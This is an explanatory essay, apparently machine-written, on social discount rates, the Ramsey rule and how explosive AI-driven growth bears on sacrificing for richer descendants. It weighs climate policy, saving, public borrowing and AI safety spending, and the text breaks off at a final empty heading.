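# Explosive AI-driven growth and the case against sacrificing for richer descendants

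## How growth sets the discount rate

Social discounting is the method economists and governments use to compare costs and benefits that fall at different times. A dam, a vaccine programme or a cut in carbon emissions costs money now and brings benefits later, often to people who are not yet alive. An analyst converts each future benefit into a present value, the sum that would do as much good today. The discount rate is the yearly rate at which that present value shrinks as the benefit moves further into the future. Even modest rates have large effects over long periods. In *Discounting*, Christian Gollier (2024) calculates that at 5 percent a year, a sure benefit of 100 in a century's time is worth 0.76 today.

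The standard formula for choosing the discount rate, the Ramsey rule, ties it to economic growth. If people in the future are richer than people now, an extra dollar will benefit them less, so the rule gives it less weight. Advanced AI might raise growth to ten percent a year or more, a pace economists call explosive (several studies use the term for thirty percent). At such rates, the formula gives very little weight to a benefit that arrives even twenty years from now. Sacrificing today for the future, including by spending money on making AI safe, therefore seems to take from poorer people to benefit richer ones. How far this conclusion holds depends on how the formula works and on its assumptions.

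### Why an extra dollar is worth less to a richer person

A hundred dollars helps someone who struggles to buy food far more than it helps a millionaire. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility, meaning that each additional unit of consumption adds less well-being than the one before.

Gollier quantifies the idea with a thought experiment adapted from the economist Arthur Okun. Croesus consumes twice as much as John. A policy would take one dollar from John and give x dollars to Croesus. If x is 1, the policy only makes the community more unequal, and nearly everyone would reject it. Gollier supposes, in line with published estimates of how much people dislike inequality, that people who don't know whether they will be John or Croesus would accept the policy only if x is at least 4.

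Now let John stand for the present generation and Croesus for a later one. In an economy that grows at 2 percent a year, consumption doubles in about 35 years, so people at that date will be to us as Croesus is to John. A dollar that we give up today must then bring them at least four dollars, which takes a return of about 4 percent a year over those 35 years. That return is the discount rate. Even without impatience, we would require it as compensation for widening the gap between ourselves and our richer successors.

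To apply this to any level of wealth, economists usually write a person's well-being as

u(c) = c^(1−η) / (1−η)

where c is consumption, a broad measure that can include clean air or safety as well as goods from shops. The Greek letter η (eta) is the elasticity of marginal utility: the percentage by which the value of an extra dollar falls when consumption rises by one percent. (At η = 1 the expression would divide by zero, and the logarithm of c takes its place.) The slope of this function, which is the well-being that one more dollar adds, equals c^(−η). With η = 2, a person who consumes twice as much gets a quarter as much from an extra dollar, which is the John and Croesus case. A person who consumes ten times as much gets a hundredth. With η = 1 the fractions would be a half and a tenth.

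Researchers disagree about both the size of η and what it measures. It can be read as a fact about people, namely how quickly extra consumption stops improving their lives. Gollier reads it as a measure of how much society dislikes inequality. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, object to combining these two meanings. They argue that η should represent only the observable fact, and that a moral concern for equality between generations belongs elsewhere in the formula.

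### From well-being to the Ramsey rule

Suppose a project slightly reduces consumption today and slightly raises it t years from now. The philosopher Hilary Greaves sets out the usual way of judging such a project in *Discounting for climate change*. An imaginary planner adds up the well-being of everyone at every date, with or without a lower weight for later dates, and approves the project if the total rises. The planner therefore needs to know how much an extra dollar of consumption t years from now adds to that total, compared with an extra dollar now.

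An extra dollar today adds c₀^(−η) to well-being, where c₀ is today's consumption per person. If consumption per person grows at a steady rate g, then after t years it has reached c₀e^(gt), and an extra dollar at that date adds

(c₀e^(gt))^(−η) = c₀^(−η) × e^(−ηgt)

The planner may also give well-being itself a lower weight because it comes later. If that weight falls at a yearly rate δ (delta), well-being at time t counts for e^(−δt) of the same well-being now. Multiply the future dollar's contribution by this weight, divide by the contribution of a dollar today, and c₀ drops out:

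e^(−δt) × e^(−ηgt) = e^(−(δ + ηg)t)

This is the present value of one dollar at time t. It falls at the yearly rate

r = δ + ηg

which is the Ramsey rule. The rate r is the consumption discount rate, and δ is the rate of pure time preference. The growth rate g refers to consumption per person, which can part company with the growth of GDP. An economy that puts a rising share of its output into new factories and machines will, for as long as it does so, produce more without letting people consume more at the same pace.

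The Ramsey rule is named after Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, whose *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928) asked how much of its income a nation should save. Beard and Kaczmarek note that the paper does not state the formula in its modern form. Ramsey showed that on the best possible path of saving, the value of an extra unit of consumption falls at a rate equal to the interest rate on savings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) therefore uses "Ramsey Rule" to mean that δ + ηg equals the return on investment. Real economies may not save optimally, and then the return on investment can differ from r. Here the Ramsey rule means only the formula for r.

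Governments use the Ramsey rule for everyday decisions. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*, the British manual for appraising public projects, sets pure time preference at 0.5 percent, η at 1 and growth at 2 percent. It adds 1 percent for the risk of catastrophe, which gives a discount rate of 3.5 percent a year.

### Discounting well-being and discounting consumption

The formula's two terms, δ and ηg, discount the future for very different reasons, and treating them as one causes much confusion. A positive δ means that a headache in twenty years matters less than an equally bad headache today, simply because it happens later. The product ηg reflects the expectation that people in twenty years will be richer, so an extra dollar will do them less good, without implying that their welfare matters less.

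Ramsey called discounting later well-being "ethically indefensible" and a product of weak imagination, but he insisted that discounting future sums of money was a separate matter. Gollier likewise sets δ at zero between generations and still discounts future consumption. So a person can consistently care about everyone equally, whenever they live, and give a future dollar a fraction of the weight of a present one.

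Suppose a project will deliver a benefit of $1 million in 20 years. The planner gives all generations the same weight, so δ is zero, and η is 2. If consumption per person grows at 2 percent a year, r is 4 percent, and the benefit is worth $1 million × e^(−0.8), or about $449,000 today. If the planner is slightly impatient and δ is 1 percent, the present value drops to about $368,000. If δ stays at zero but growth rises from 2 to 10 percent, the present value drops to about $18,300.

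Economists and philosophers have disagreed about the size of δ for a century, and it matters a great deal in slow-growing economies. Greaves attributes the disagreement between the economists Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus over how much to spend on climate change almost entirely to their discount rates, which were 1.4 percent for Stern and 5 percent for Nordhaus. A good part of that gap comes from δ. Under explosive growth, the dispute matters much less in practice for benefits of this kind, because ηg is much larger than any δ that either side has proposed.

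### Growth at ten and thirty percent

AI could make such growth rates possible by removing the scarcity of workers. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) starts from an economy in which production needs both machines and people. Output can be reinvested in more machines but not in more workers, so growth depends on technology that makes each worker more productive. In the developed world, that technology has improved by about 2 percent a year since the Industrial Revolution. If AI and robots can do the workers' jobs, including building more machines, the stock of machines can compound without being limited by the number of workers. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) describes this change as making labour accumulable, meaning that a society can obtain more of it by reinvesting what it produces. Automated research would raise growth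 further, because more output can fund more artificial researchers, who find better technology, which raises output again. New ideas tend to become harder to find, which slows this process, but *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) shows that growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome that tendency.

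For the $1 million benefit, still with δ = 0 and η = 2, the consequences are as follows.

| Growth of consumption per person (g) | Consumption in 20 years, as a multiple of today's | Consumption discount rate (r) | Present value of $1 million in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.5 | 4% | $449,000 |
| 10% | 7.4 | 20% | $18,300 |
| 30% | 403 | 60% | $6 |

The last figure follows from simple arithmetic. After twenty years of 30 percent growth, the average person consumes about 403 times as much as today. With η = 2, an extra dollar does that person 1/403², or about 1/163,000, as much good as it would do someone now, so a million dollars then is worth about six dollars today. A sacrifice of $100 today would therefore have to yield about $16 million in twenty years to be worthwhile. At 10 percent growth it would have to yield about $5,500, and at 2 percent only $223.

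These figures use continuous compounding, in which growth builds on itself at every moment. If 30 percent growth instead means that each year's consumption is 1.3 times the last, people end up about 190 times richer and the present value is $28 rather than $6. The choice of convention changes the present value more than fourfold at 30 percent growth but hardly matters at 2 percent. Even at 30 percent, both values lead to the same decision about almost any project.

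When δ is zero, the discount depends only on how much richer the recipients are when the benefit reaches them, not on how long they wait. Ten years of 2 percent growth followed by ten years at 30 percent give a present value of about $1,660, and so does the reverse order. A benefit that arrives before the boom begins keeps most of its value, however fast the economy grows afterwards.

Ramsey had already written that inventions which make income easier to obtain are a reason to save less now. He added that they may also be a reason to save more, because they may create new needs that people could meet better if they had saved beforehand. The formula captures only his first point because it treats consumption as a single quantity that grows.

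### What the formula takes for granted

The derivation assumes that the benefit is a small amount of consumption, that it goes to the average person, that the growth path is fixed, and that the recipients exist. Each assumption is reasonable for a new road in an ordinary economy.

The first condition is needed because the derivation uses the slope of the well-being function at a single point, which is enough for small changes. In *What is the correct intergenerational discount rate?*, Tyler Cowen argues that most choices between generations involve changes in individual wealth too large for this treatment. Suppose consumption has grown at 30 percent for twenty years and a disaster then throws everyone back to today's standard of living. Multiplying the lost dollars by the value of a dollar to people 400 times richer than us understates the harm by a factor of about 400, because each dollar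 they lose makes the next one more valuable to them. Greaves accepts the limitation but thinks the marginal method is still of some use even for very large decisions. It can show whether spending a little more or a little less would improve any given plan, and an analyst can get near the best plan by testing one after another.

Discounting at r also requires the benefit to be *consumption*, something that people can exchange for other goods at a stable rate. Some things become scarcer as ordinary goods become plentiful, and Greaves and Gollier both give the natural environment as the leading example. For a scarce good, Gollier subtracts from r the rate at which its value rises relative to ordinary goods. At 10 percent growth, r is 20 percent. If the value people place on a wetland, relative to ordinary goods, also rises by 10 percent a year, a stretch of wetland worth $1 million at today's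 valuation and available in 20 years has a present value of about $135,000 instead of $18,300.

The calculation uses the average person's consumption for convenience, but strictly it should use the consumption of whoever pays and whoever receives. If some people miss out on growth, so that in twenty years they live as the average person lives today, then giving them a million dollars at that point is worth a full million now, however fast the economy around them grows. Greaves points out that climate policy is already somewhat like this, because its costs fall mainly on the richest people alive and its benefits go disproportionately to the poorest people of the present and the future. Gollier argues that anyone who discounts dollars for richer descendants should also discount dollars for richer contemporaries, using the same η, which many users of the formula overlook. With η = 2, a dollar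 for someone on a tenth of the average income should count a hundred times as much as a dollar for the average person.

The formula assumes that the project does not affect the growth rate, g. If a policy changes how fast the economy grows, or whether a boom happens at all, the planner has to compare total well-being in the two futures directly. Uncertainty about growth causes a related difficulty. Suppose that growth will be either 2 or 30 percent, with even odds. Gollier's method applies the Ramsey rule separately in each possible future and averages the resulting present values, which gives about $225,000. Applying the rule to the average growth rate, 16 percent, gives only about $1,660. Nearly all of the $225,000 comes from the slow future, where people would have the most use for the money, so a fair chance that the boom never comes is enough to keep much of the benefit's value.

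Lastly, a future benefit has value only if someone is there to receive it. Ramsey assumed a community that goes on forever with constant numbers, and he ruled out misfortunes that would sweep away its savings. Modern versions let the population change but treat its size as settled in advance, so they compare only what the philosopher Derek Parfit called "Same Numbers Choices". The usual way to account for the risk of extinction is to include it in δ, because well-being that may never occur deserves less weight in proportion to the chance that it will not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy justifies a positive δ on this ground, even for a strict utilitarian. Stern used 0.1 percent a year for extinction risk. The separate term in the British formula, which HM Treasury's *Findings and Recommendations Green Book Discount Rate Review* writes as L, covers catastrophes more broadly. A risk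 of this kind of 1 percent a year reduces the value of a benefit twenty years away by 18 percent.

Beard and Kaczmarek add that the discount rate should include only background risk, which the decision cannot influence. This restriction matters for spending to prevent disasters. If a choice raises or lowers the chance of extinction, the planner must count the well-being at stake for or against that choice. Including such a risk in δ would treat the danger as a reason to care less about the people the project is meant to save.

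## The case against sacrificing for richer descendants

The claim that saving for the future takes from the poor to give to the rich comes from the economics of climate change. Cutting emissions costs money now, and most of the benefit goes to people who will probably be much richer. *Weighing the Costs and Benefits of Climate Change to Our Children* (Dietz, Groom and Pizer, 2016) illustrates this with DICE, Nordhaus's model of the economy and the climate. Under the model's standard assumptions, keeping warming below 2°C costs up to nearly 4 percent of world consumption in 2060, while most of the damage it avoids would come after 2100. The economy grows more than tenfold by 2200, with or without emissions cuts. The policy returns 2.9 percent a year, just short of the 3 percent discount rate that the US government then used for climate benefits.

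### From Schelling to the Stern Review

In *Intergenerational Discounting*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1995) argued that cutting emissions redistributes income. The people who pay are not postponing their own consumption, so their impatience is largely irrelevant. Who gives and who receives does matter, and he observed that "we rarely deliberately transfer consumption from the less to the more well-to-do".

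In Schelling's own example, rich countries would pay for most of the early emission cuts, and the descendants of people in poor countries would gain most. In *Intergenerational and International Discounting* (2000), he therefore called the policy a form of foreign aid, which moves consumption from richer people to poorer ones. He objected to the choice of beneficiaries, in passages collected in Tol's *The neglected contributions of Thomas C. Schelling* (2026). He found it strange to give up one or two percent of national income for fifty years to help future Indians, Chinese and Indonesians, but not a tenth of that to help the poorer ones already alive. He wrote that today's poor have the stronger claim because an extra dollar does them more good.

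Explosive growth that reached poor families would soon make their descendants richer than today's taxpayers in rich countries. Suppose a family consumes a tenth of what a typical taxpayer in a rich country does today. If its consumption grows at 2 percent a year, its descendants will reach the taxpayer's current level in 115 years. At 10 percent, they will reach it in 23. Any sacrifice the taxpayer makes now to help descendants who live after that point would benefit people richer than the taxpayer.

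Gollier's chapter *The Ramsey Rule* makes the same point about investment in general, which in a growing economy means that poor consumers sacrifice for wealthier ones. Beckerman and Hepburn (2007), in *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review*, add that the losers have no prospect of compensation. Within one country, people who lose from one public project may gain from the next, or the government can compensate them through taxes and benefits. But no government spans the generations, and people living a century from now can't repay those who sacrificed for them.

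Nordhaus objected to the discount rate in the Stern Review, a 2006 report for the British government that called for rapid action on climate change. Scientific American's *The Ethics of Climate Change* calculates that a trillion dollars' worth of goods a century away is worth $247 billion now at Stern's rate of 1.4 percent, but $2.5 billion at Nordhaus's rate. In a passage quoted in a Cato Institute article, Nordhaus called Stern's method "Government House utilitarianism", likening it to the rule of colonial officials who imposed their own ethics on the people they governed. He preferred a discount rate in line with market returns, which reflect how much people choose to save.

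That objection challenges Stern's authority to choose a discount rate as well as his arithmetic, but the authority of market rates is also questionable. As the Cato article points out, they mostly reflect the choices of people rich enough to save. Poorer people, who place more weight on immediate needs, might demand a higher rate, and future people, who would presumably want a lower one, have no say.

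### Why η must exceed one

The future benefit in the earlier example was fixed at $1 million, but many benefits grow with the economy. A flood that destroys 1 percent of everything people own costs a rich society more dollars than a poor one, so preventing it is worth more dollars too.

Suppose that a policy delivers a share s of consumption per person at time t. Consumption will then be c₀e^(gt), so the benefit in dollars is s × c₀e^(gt). Discounting it at r = δ + ηg gives a present value of

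s × c₀e^(gt) × e^(−(δ + ηg)t) = s × c₀ × e^(−(δ + (η−1)g)t)

A benefit that is a fixed share of consumption therefore loses value at the yearly rate δ + (η−1)g. Growth makes the benefit larger but also makes each dollar of it less useful to the people who receive it. If η is above one, the second effect is stronger, so faster growth lowers the benefit's present value. If η equals one, the two effects cancel, and if it is below one, faster growth raises the present value.

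The table shows what 1 percent of income in twenty years is worth as a percentage of income today, if δ is zero and people spend a constant share of their income.

| η | 2% growth | 10% growth | 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.22% | 2.7% | 20% |
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1.5 | 0.82% | 0.37% | 0.05% |
| 2 | 0.67% | 0.135% | 0.002% |

Stern set η at one, which means that a 1 percent change in income has roughly the same value whenever it happens and whoever receives it (Quiggin 2006). On Stern's assumptions, then, even 30 percent growth would hardly weaken the case for a benefit proportional to income. Only his small δ would reduce the benefit's value, by about 2 percent over twenty years.

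Several economists thought his η was too low. Beckerman and Hepburn report that Partha Dasgupta thought a value of one was not egalitarian enough, Martin Weitzman used 2, and Gollier favoured 2 to 4. With any of the higher figures, the case against sacrifice gets stronger as growth speeds up. But Beckerman and Hepburn also think that η represents too many things at once, namely how much people dislike risk, inequality among their contemporaries, and inequality between generations. Someone can be very cautious about risk and care little about inequality, or the reverse. This matters for any policy that works like insurance, because a higher η lowers the value of making rich descendants richer and raises the value of protecting people against heavy losses.

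The threshold of one also depends on the benefit staying in proportion to income. DICE assumes that a given amount of warming destroys the same percentage of output however rich people are. Schelling expected the percentage to fall, because richer societies depend less on farming and can afford better protection. Tol tests this in DICE with an elasticity of −0.36, which means that when income rises by 1 percent, the share of output lost to climate change falls by 0.36 percent. After twenty years of 10 percent growth, that share would be about half what it is now, and the threshold for η would drop from 1 to 0.64. Other economists Tol cites assume that growth makes societies more vulnerable, which would raise the threshold. In general, if the dollar value of a benefit rises by ε percent for each 1 percent rise in consumption, its discount rate is δ + (η−ε)g, so growth raises the rate only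 if η is larger than ε.

### Saving less, borrowing more and helping today's poor

Suppose people expect 10 percent annual growth to make them 7.4 times richer in twenty years, whatever they save. With η = 2 and no impatience, a dollar saved today must grow to about $55 by then to be worth saving. At a return of 5 percent a year, it grows to $2.72. They should therefore save less and spend more of their income now.

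The case against sacrificing depends heavily on the assumption that growth will arrive whether or not people save for it. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, consider a planner who expects AI to raise growth. The planner may cut saving so that people alive now share in the coming gains, and the reason to do so is stronger when η is high. If η is low, the planner may instead save more to take advantage of the better returns that AI makes possible.

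Government borrowing is another way to bring some of the future's wealth forward. The law professor Lawrence Zelenak asked, without endorsing an answer, what Robin Hood would do if he could travel through time (recounted in Buchanan 2016, *Robin Hood Travels Through Time*). Official American forecasts showed living standards more than tripling over 75 years, so Robin Hood might well take from the great-grandchildren and give to their ancestors. A government can try something similar by running a deficit to help poor people now and leaving richer future taxpayers to repay the debt.

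The benefit of this borrowing depends on the interest rate. Suppose a government borrows 1 percent of today's income at 5 percent interest and repays everything after twenty years of 10 percent growth. The debt will have grown to 2.7 percent of today's income, but that is only 0.37 percent of income at the time of repayment. With η = 2, repayment reduces future taxpayers' well-being by about a twentieth of what the loan originally added. But lenders who foresee the boom may ask for 20 percent interest. Repayment then takes about 7.4 percent of future income and the gain disappears, because borrowing helps only while the interest rate is below δ + ηg.

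Even modest growth from AI would make existing debts easier to carry. Dynan and colleagues estimate that an extra half a percentage point of yearly productivity growth would leave US federal debt after thirty years 39 percentage points of GDP below the currently projected 175 percent. But they decline to draw a conclusion about deficits from the planner's reasoning, because the right deficit also depends on how private saving responds and on whether the country was saving too much or too little before AI arrived. Their most dramatic scenario adds only one percentage point to productivity growth, so we can infer little from it about a boom of ten percent.

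The case for helping today's poor depends less on forecasts. With η = 2, a dollar does about 5,460 times as much good for someone who now lives on a tenth of the average income as for an average person after twenty years of 10 percent growth. If the boom never comes, a dollar still does a hundred times as much good for that poor person as for the average person today. Buchanan reaches a similar conclusion without appealing to growth. He rejects the idea of justice between generations and asks only that richer people help poorer people, whenever they live. He also doubts that helping the poor through progressive taxes, income support and public education reduces future living standards.

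Helping the poor now can also protect their descendants. Tol credits early warnings and storm shelters with cutting the death toll of major storms and floods in Bangladesh from hundreds of thousands to hundreds. Malaria deaths in Africa fell by half, and he counts bed nets among the most successful programmes. Neither effort was aimed mainly at climate change, but both reduced the harm that a warmer climate can do. But in the few studies that compare general development aid with emission cuts, aid reduced climate damage more than emission cuts did in some countries and less in others.

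The same curvature that makes gifts to the rich less valuable also limits the value of becoming rich. With η = 2, a person's well-being is −1/c, where c is consumption, so it rises towards zero but never passes it. A tenfold rise in consumption provides 90 percent of the well-being that unlimited growth could add. Halving an average person's consumption for a year would reduce their well-being by as much as unlimited wealth for a year would increase it. The case against sacrificing much to make descendants richer therefore also applies to sacrificing much to make the boom faster.

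### Which sacrifices the argument covers

A public savings fund is the simplest example. With η = 2, if consumption grows at 2 percent a year, the discount rate is 4 percent, so a 5 percent annual return justifies the saving. If consumption grows at 10 percent, the discount rate is 20 percent, and the same return is far too low.

The case for long-lived infrastructure is only a little stronger. With η = 2, a bridge that provides the same dollar benefit every year, forever, is worth 25 times its yearly benefit when growth is 2 percent and 5 times when growth is 10 percent. At 10 percent growth, 98 percent of that value comes in the first twenty years, so there is almost no reason to pay extra for a bridge that lasts a century. A bridge mainly saves time, though, and people with higher incomes will pay more to save an hour. If the benefit grows as fast as income, the bridge is worth 50 times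 its initial yearly benefit at 2 percent growth and 10 times at 10 percent, so faster growth still removes four-fifths of its value.

Stockpiling ordinary goods is the worst way to save for richer descendants. Grain and fuel earn no return in storage and cost money to keep, and a richer society could buy more of them with less effort. Emergency reserves are an exception, because they would go to people whom a disaster had just made poor, and a sack of grain could be worth more to them than to anyone alive today. Rendall, in *Discounting, Climate Change, and the Ecological Fallacy*, warns against discounting such benefits merely because people will be richer on average.

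The same argument applies to some spending on AI safety. Researchers' salaries, computing power for tests and any income lost to slower deployment all reduce present consumption, while many of the beneficiaries will be richer. Suppose more reliable systems would prevent fraud and breakdowns that cost 1 percent of income in twenty years. At 10 percent growth and η = 2, that protection is worth only 0.135 percent of income today.

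Other safety spending could determine whether a boom happens, in which case the formula for small changes no longer applies. Suppose consumption stays constant without AI, and a safety programme raises the chance of fifty years of 10 percent growth by one percentage point. With η = 2, a constant population and equal weight for everyone, the programme would be worth up to 29 percent of one year's consumption. The beneficiaries are richer than the people who pay, and each gains only a limited amount of well-being in any one year, but the gains are large and last for half a century.

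The case against sacrificing for richer descendants is weakest for spending that prevents deaths. In *What is the correct intergenerational discount rate?*, Cowen rejects the idea that future people's greater wealth justifies discounting the loss of their lives. A rich person who dies loses far more than one who loses a few dollars. Safety spending can therefore plausibly be called a transfer to the rich when it protects income, but much less plausibly when it protects lives.

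### Do duties to descendants depend on their wealth?

Everything so far has measured what people owe their descendants by how much good an extra dollar would do them. Some obligations don't depend on how much the recipient would benefit. For example, someone who borrows a house should return it in good order even if the owner is a millionaire.

The philosopher John Rawls proposed a duty of this kind in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), although he thought that justice between generations severely tests any ethical theory. He based his just savings principle on what people would agree every generation should save if they did not know which generation they belonged to. He concluded that each generation should help build just institutions and then preserve them. Poorer generations may save less than richer ones, but the duty does not weaken merely because the next generation will be better off.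 Rawls did not apply his rule that inequalities must benefit the worst off to relations between generations, because later people cannot improve the position of earlier ones.

Rawls's principle nevertheless gives little support to saving just to make descendants richer. It requires no further saving once just institutions are secure, and Rawls criticised utilitarian reasoning because it might demand heavy sacrifices from poor generations for the sake of much richer ones. A country with working courts and elections would have no duty to build up a fund for descendants who will be seven times richer, though it would still have a duty to keep those institutions from collapsing, whatever its descendants earn. Some spending on AI safety could fall under that duty.

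Cowen offers a different reason to keep investing. In *Caring about the Distant Future* (2007), he accepts that rich people may get less from an additional dollar but denies that this is a reason to discount their *welfare*. He recommends maximizing sustainable economic growth within the limits of human rights, and redistributing only to the extent that it helps growth. His example of such redistribution, in a Cato Unbound essay (2019), is a programme against malnutrition. Cowen believes that this policy serves even the very poor, because the benefits of growth keep compounding, while dividing up today's wealth helps them only once.

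This reasoning, taken far enough, could favour giving money to the rich, because they save more of it. Cowen has mentioned that argument without endorsing it. A commentator at Econlib replies that consumption is what counts. He wishes he had saved less when he was young, because an extra $100 to spend then would have been worth more to him than an extra $2,000 now.

Explosive growth makes the reply stronger. Cowen calculates that one additional percentage point of growth would make a society three times richer after about 110 years than it would otherwise have been. But in an economy that already grows at 10 percent, people after 110 years are some 59,000 times richer than people today even without the additional point. With η = 2, a 1 percent raise for an average person now adds nearly 900 times as much to well-being as tripling the consumption of one of those descendants. Poor people alive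 today benefit from compounding only if they share in the growth and live long enough to see it. Cowen's case holds up best where growth brings cures and longer lives, because those do more for people than more of the kind of consumption they already have.

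## The case for investing at high returns instead

The case against sacrifice compares the people who pay now with the people who benefit later, but another test compares two ways of helping the later group. A government that wants to spend a million dollars on a sea wall for the next generation could invest the money instead, let the returns build up and hand over the proceeds. On this view, the sea wall is worth building only if it would do more for the next generation than the proceeds would. Economists use the term "social opportunity cost of capital" for the return that society gives up by not investing the money.

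AI could make that return very high. With continuous compounding, a dollar invested at 15 percent grows to about $20 in 20 years. A project that costs $1 million and brings descendants $10 million in 20 years then fails the test, even though it pays back ten times its cost. Investing $500,000 would give them the same $10 million and leave the other $500,000 for people alive today. In *Temporal Discounting and Climate Change*, Kelleher (2024) traces this form of the argument to the legal scholars David Weisbach and Cass Sunstein, who applied it to climate policy.

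The argument does not depend on η. Someone who thinks a dollar does a rich person as much good as it does a poor person can still object to a project that gives descendants less than the same money would in a bank account.

### Two ways to charge for lost investment

In the 1960s economists disagreed about which return to use as the discount rate. One camp favoured the pre-tax return on private investment, while the other favoured the after-tax return to savers, because that is what persuades people to postpone consumption. Harberger and Jenkins (2015), in *Musings on the Social Discount Rate*, describe the compromise that many of them reached. They asked what would probably have happened to the money otherwise, rather than what its best alternative use was. When a government borrows, some of the money comes from firms that drop their investment plans and some from households that save more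 and consume less. The discount rate is then an average of the two returns, weighted by how much of the money comes from each source.

In their example, investment earns 12 percent before tax and savers keep 4 percent. The government raises $1 million, of which $750,000 would have gone into investment and $250,000 into consumption. The weighted average is 0.75 × 12% + 0.25 × 4%, or 10 percent.

Economists in the time preference tradition discount at 4 percent instead, but they first raise the project's cost to allow for the lost investment. They multiply that investment by the shadow price of capital, the amount of present consumption that is worth as much as one dollar of investment. Let ρ be the return on investment and r the consumption discount rate. If the owners consume the income each year, a dollar of investment provides ρ a year forever, which has a present value of ρ/r. The shadow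 price here is therefore 12/4, or $3, and the project costs 0.75 × $3 + 0.25 × $1 = $2.50 for each dollar the government raises.

The two methods give the same verdict on a project with a steady, permanent benefit. If f is the share of the money that comes from investment, the weighted average is

ω = fρ + (1 − f)r

and the cost of a dollar, measured in consumption, is

f × ρ/r + (1 − f) = ω/r

A project that yields b per dollar every year has benefits worth b/r per dollar, so it passes if b is at least ω. In the example, a $1 million project must yield $100,000 a year under either method.

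The agreement no longer holds when a benefit arrives all at once in the distant future. A project that pays out once, after fifty years, must return about $148 per dollar at a discount rate of 10 percent, but only $18.50 at 4 percent with each dollar of cost counted as $2.50. The gap depends on what the owners of the lost investment would have done with their income. Discounting at 10 percent for fifty years treats that income as reinvested at 10 percent, while the shadow price in this example treats it as spent. Broughel (2023), in comments to the White House budget office, argues that the opportunity cost depends on how much people reinvest. For example, if they reinvest 80 percent of a 7 percent return, the opportunity cost is 5.6 percent. By the same reasoning, a dollar at 15 percent becomes $11 after twenty years rather than $20, because people spend the other fifth of the income along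 the way.

Moore and Vining, in *The Social Rate of Time Preference and the Social Discount Rate*, defend the time preference method and think that most government projects need no shadow price because they mainly affect consumption. AI safety measures seem less likely to affect mainly consumption. If a rule makes developers spend more on testing, much of that money would probably have gone into computing power otherwise.

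Ramsey found that when society saves the right amount, the return on investment, r, equals the discount rate, ρ = δ + ηg. Otherwise, saving a little more or less would make society better off. When the two rates are equal, their weighted average is r whatever the weights, and the shadow price is one. The choice of method therefore matters only in economies that save too little or too much.

### What drives returns and time preference apart

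Taxes account for the gap in Harberger and Jenkins's example. Business and property taxes take half of the 12 percent, and a personal income tax takes a third of the remaining 6, which leaves savers with 4. The 8 points of tax still benefit society, because the government can spend them. Savers ignore that benefit when they decide how much to save, so they save too little.

Private returns can also overstate an investment's benefit to society. The US Office of Management and Budget's *Circular A-4* (2023), which sets out how federal agencies should weigh costs and benefits, lists market power and unpriced harm to third parties among the reasons returns on capital can stay above the rate of time preference. A company that raises its prices because it has no competitors earns more on its capital, but much of the increase is a loss to its customers.

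Risk also raises average returns. OMB's *Circular A-94 Appendix D* (2023), which covered federal spending programmes, added a standard 1.1 percentage points for risk to a risk-free rate of 2 percent. The correction for AI could be far larger, because AI investments may pay best in the future where people need the money least. Suppose an AI fund turns $1 into $40 after twenty years if the economy grows at 10 percent, and into nothing if it grows at 2 percent. If the two futures are equally likely, the fund pays $20 on average, a return of 15 percent. But it pays only when people are 7.4 times richer, so with η = 2 and no impatience, the dollar in the fund is worth 37 cents. A bond that returns 5 percent in either future grows to only $2.72 but is worth 64 cents, because it also pays when people are still relatively poor.

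Limits on borrowing can push the gap the other way. A nurse who expects to be seven times richer in twenty years would like to spend some of that income now, but few banks would lend against it. She therefore consumes less than she would like, and a dollar today is worth more to her than the market interest rate implies. If many households are in her position, the Ramsey rate can stay above the return on investment for years.

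### Returns of 15 and 30 percent

At 10 percent growth, with η = 2 and δ = 0, the Ramsey rate is 20 percent. The return on capital could fall on either side of it. Harberger and Jenkins estimate returns from national accounts with the formula

ρ = a(g + d)/s − d

where a is the share of output that goes to owners of capital, s is the share of output that society invests, d is the rate at which capital wears out and g is here the growth of GDP. For advanced economies this gives 9 to 12 percent, before they adjust for such things as public infrastructure, land and monopoly profits. Put 10 percent growth into it, with d at their 4 percent. If capital receives 40 percent of output and society invests 30 percent, the return is about 15 percent. If automation raises capital's share to 60 percent and society invests 25 percent, it is about 30 percent.

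| Return on investment | $1 after 20 years | Present value at a Ramsey rate of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | $20 | $0.37 |
| 20% | $55 | $1.00 |
| 30% | $403 | $7.39 |

At a 15 percent return, the fund turns a dollar into $20, well short of the required $55, so the case for saving less still holds. A project that returned 17 percent would give descendants $30 per dollar and beat the fund, but it would still not justify a sacrifice. Such a project makes sense only for money that someone has irrevocably committed to descendants, such as an endowment.

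At a 30 percent return, the conclusion reverses. An extra dollar does descendants only 1/55 as much good as it does people today, but each dollar saved grows to $403, so society is saving too little even though its descendants will be far richer. Anyone who opposes sacrifice only because descendants will be rich has to accept that society should save more in this case.

The high return is still a reason to reject weaker projects. A project that earns 25 percent turns $1 into $148 after twenty years, well above the $55 that the Ramsey rule requires. It is worth doing if the money would otherwise have been consumed, but not if it would have earned 30 percent for the same people. The shadow price of a dollar of investment that earns 30 percent is $1.50 of consumption if its owners spend the income each year, and $3 if they reinvest half. If they reinvest two-thirds, the investment grows as fast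 as the discount rate and its value has no upper limit, so these rates cannot all last forever. OMB's suggested range for the shadow price in 2023 was only 1.0 to 1.2. The low end assumes that foreign money replaces any investment a policy displaces, which cannot happen in a worldwide boom because there is no outside lender.

Neither gap should be permanent. If people respond to a 30 percent return by saving more, they consume less now and more later, so consumption grows faster and the Ramsey rate rises. The extra capital also lowers the return. How quickly the two rates meet depends on the taxes, risks and borrowing limits that separated them.

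### Would descendants get the money?

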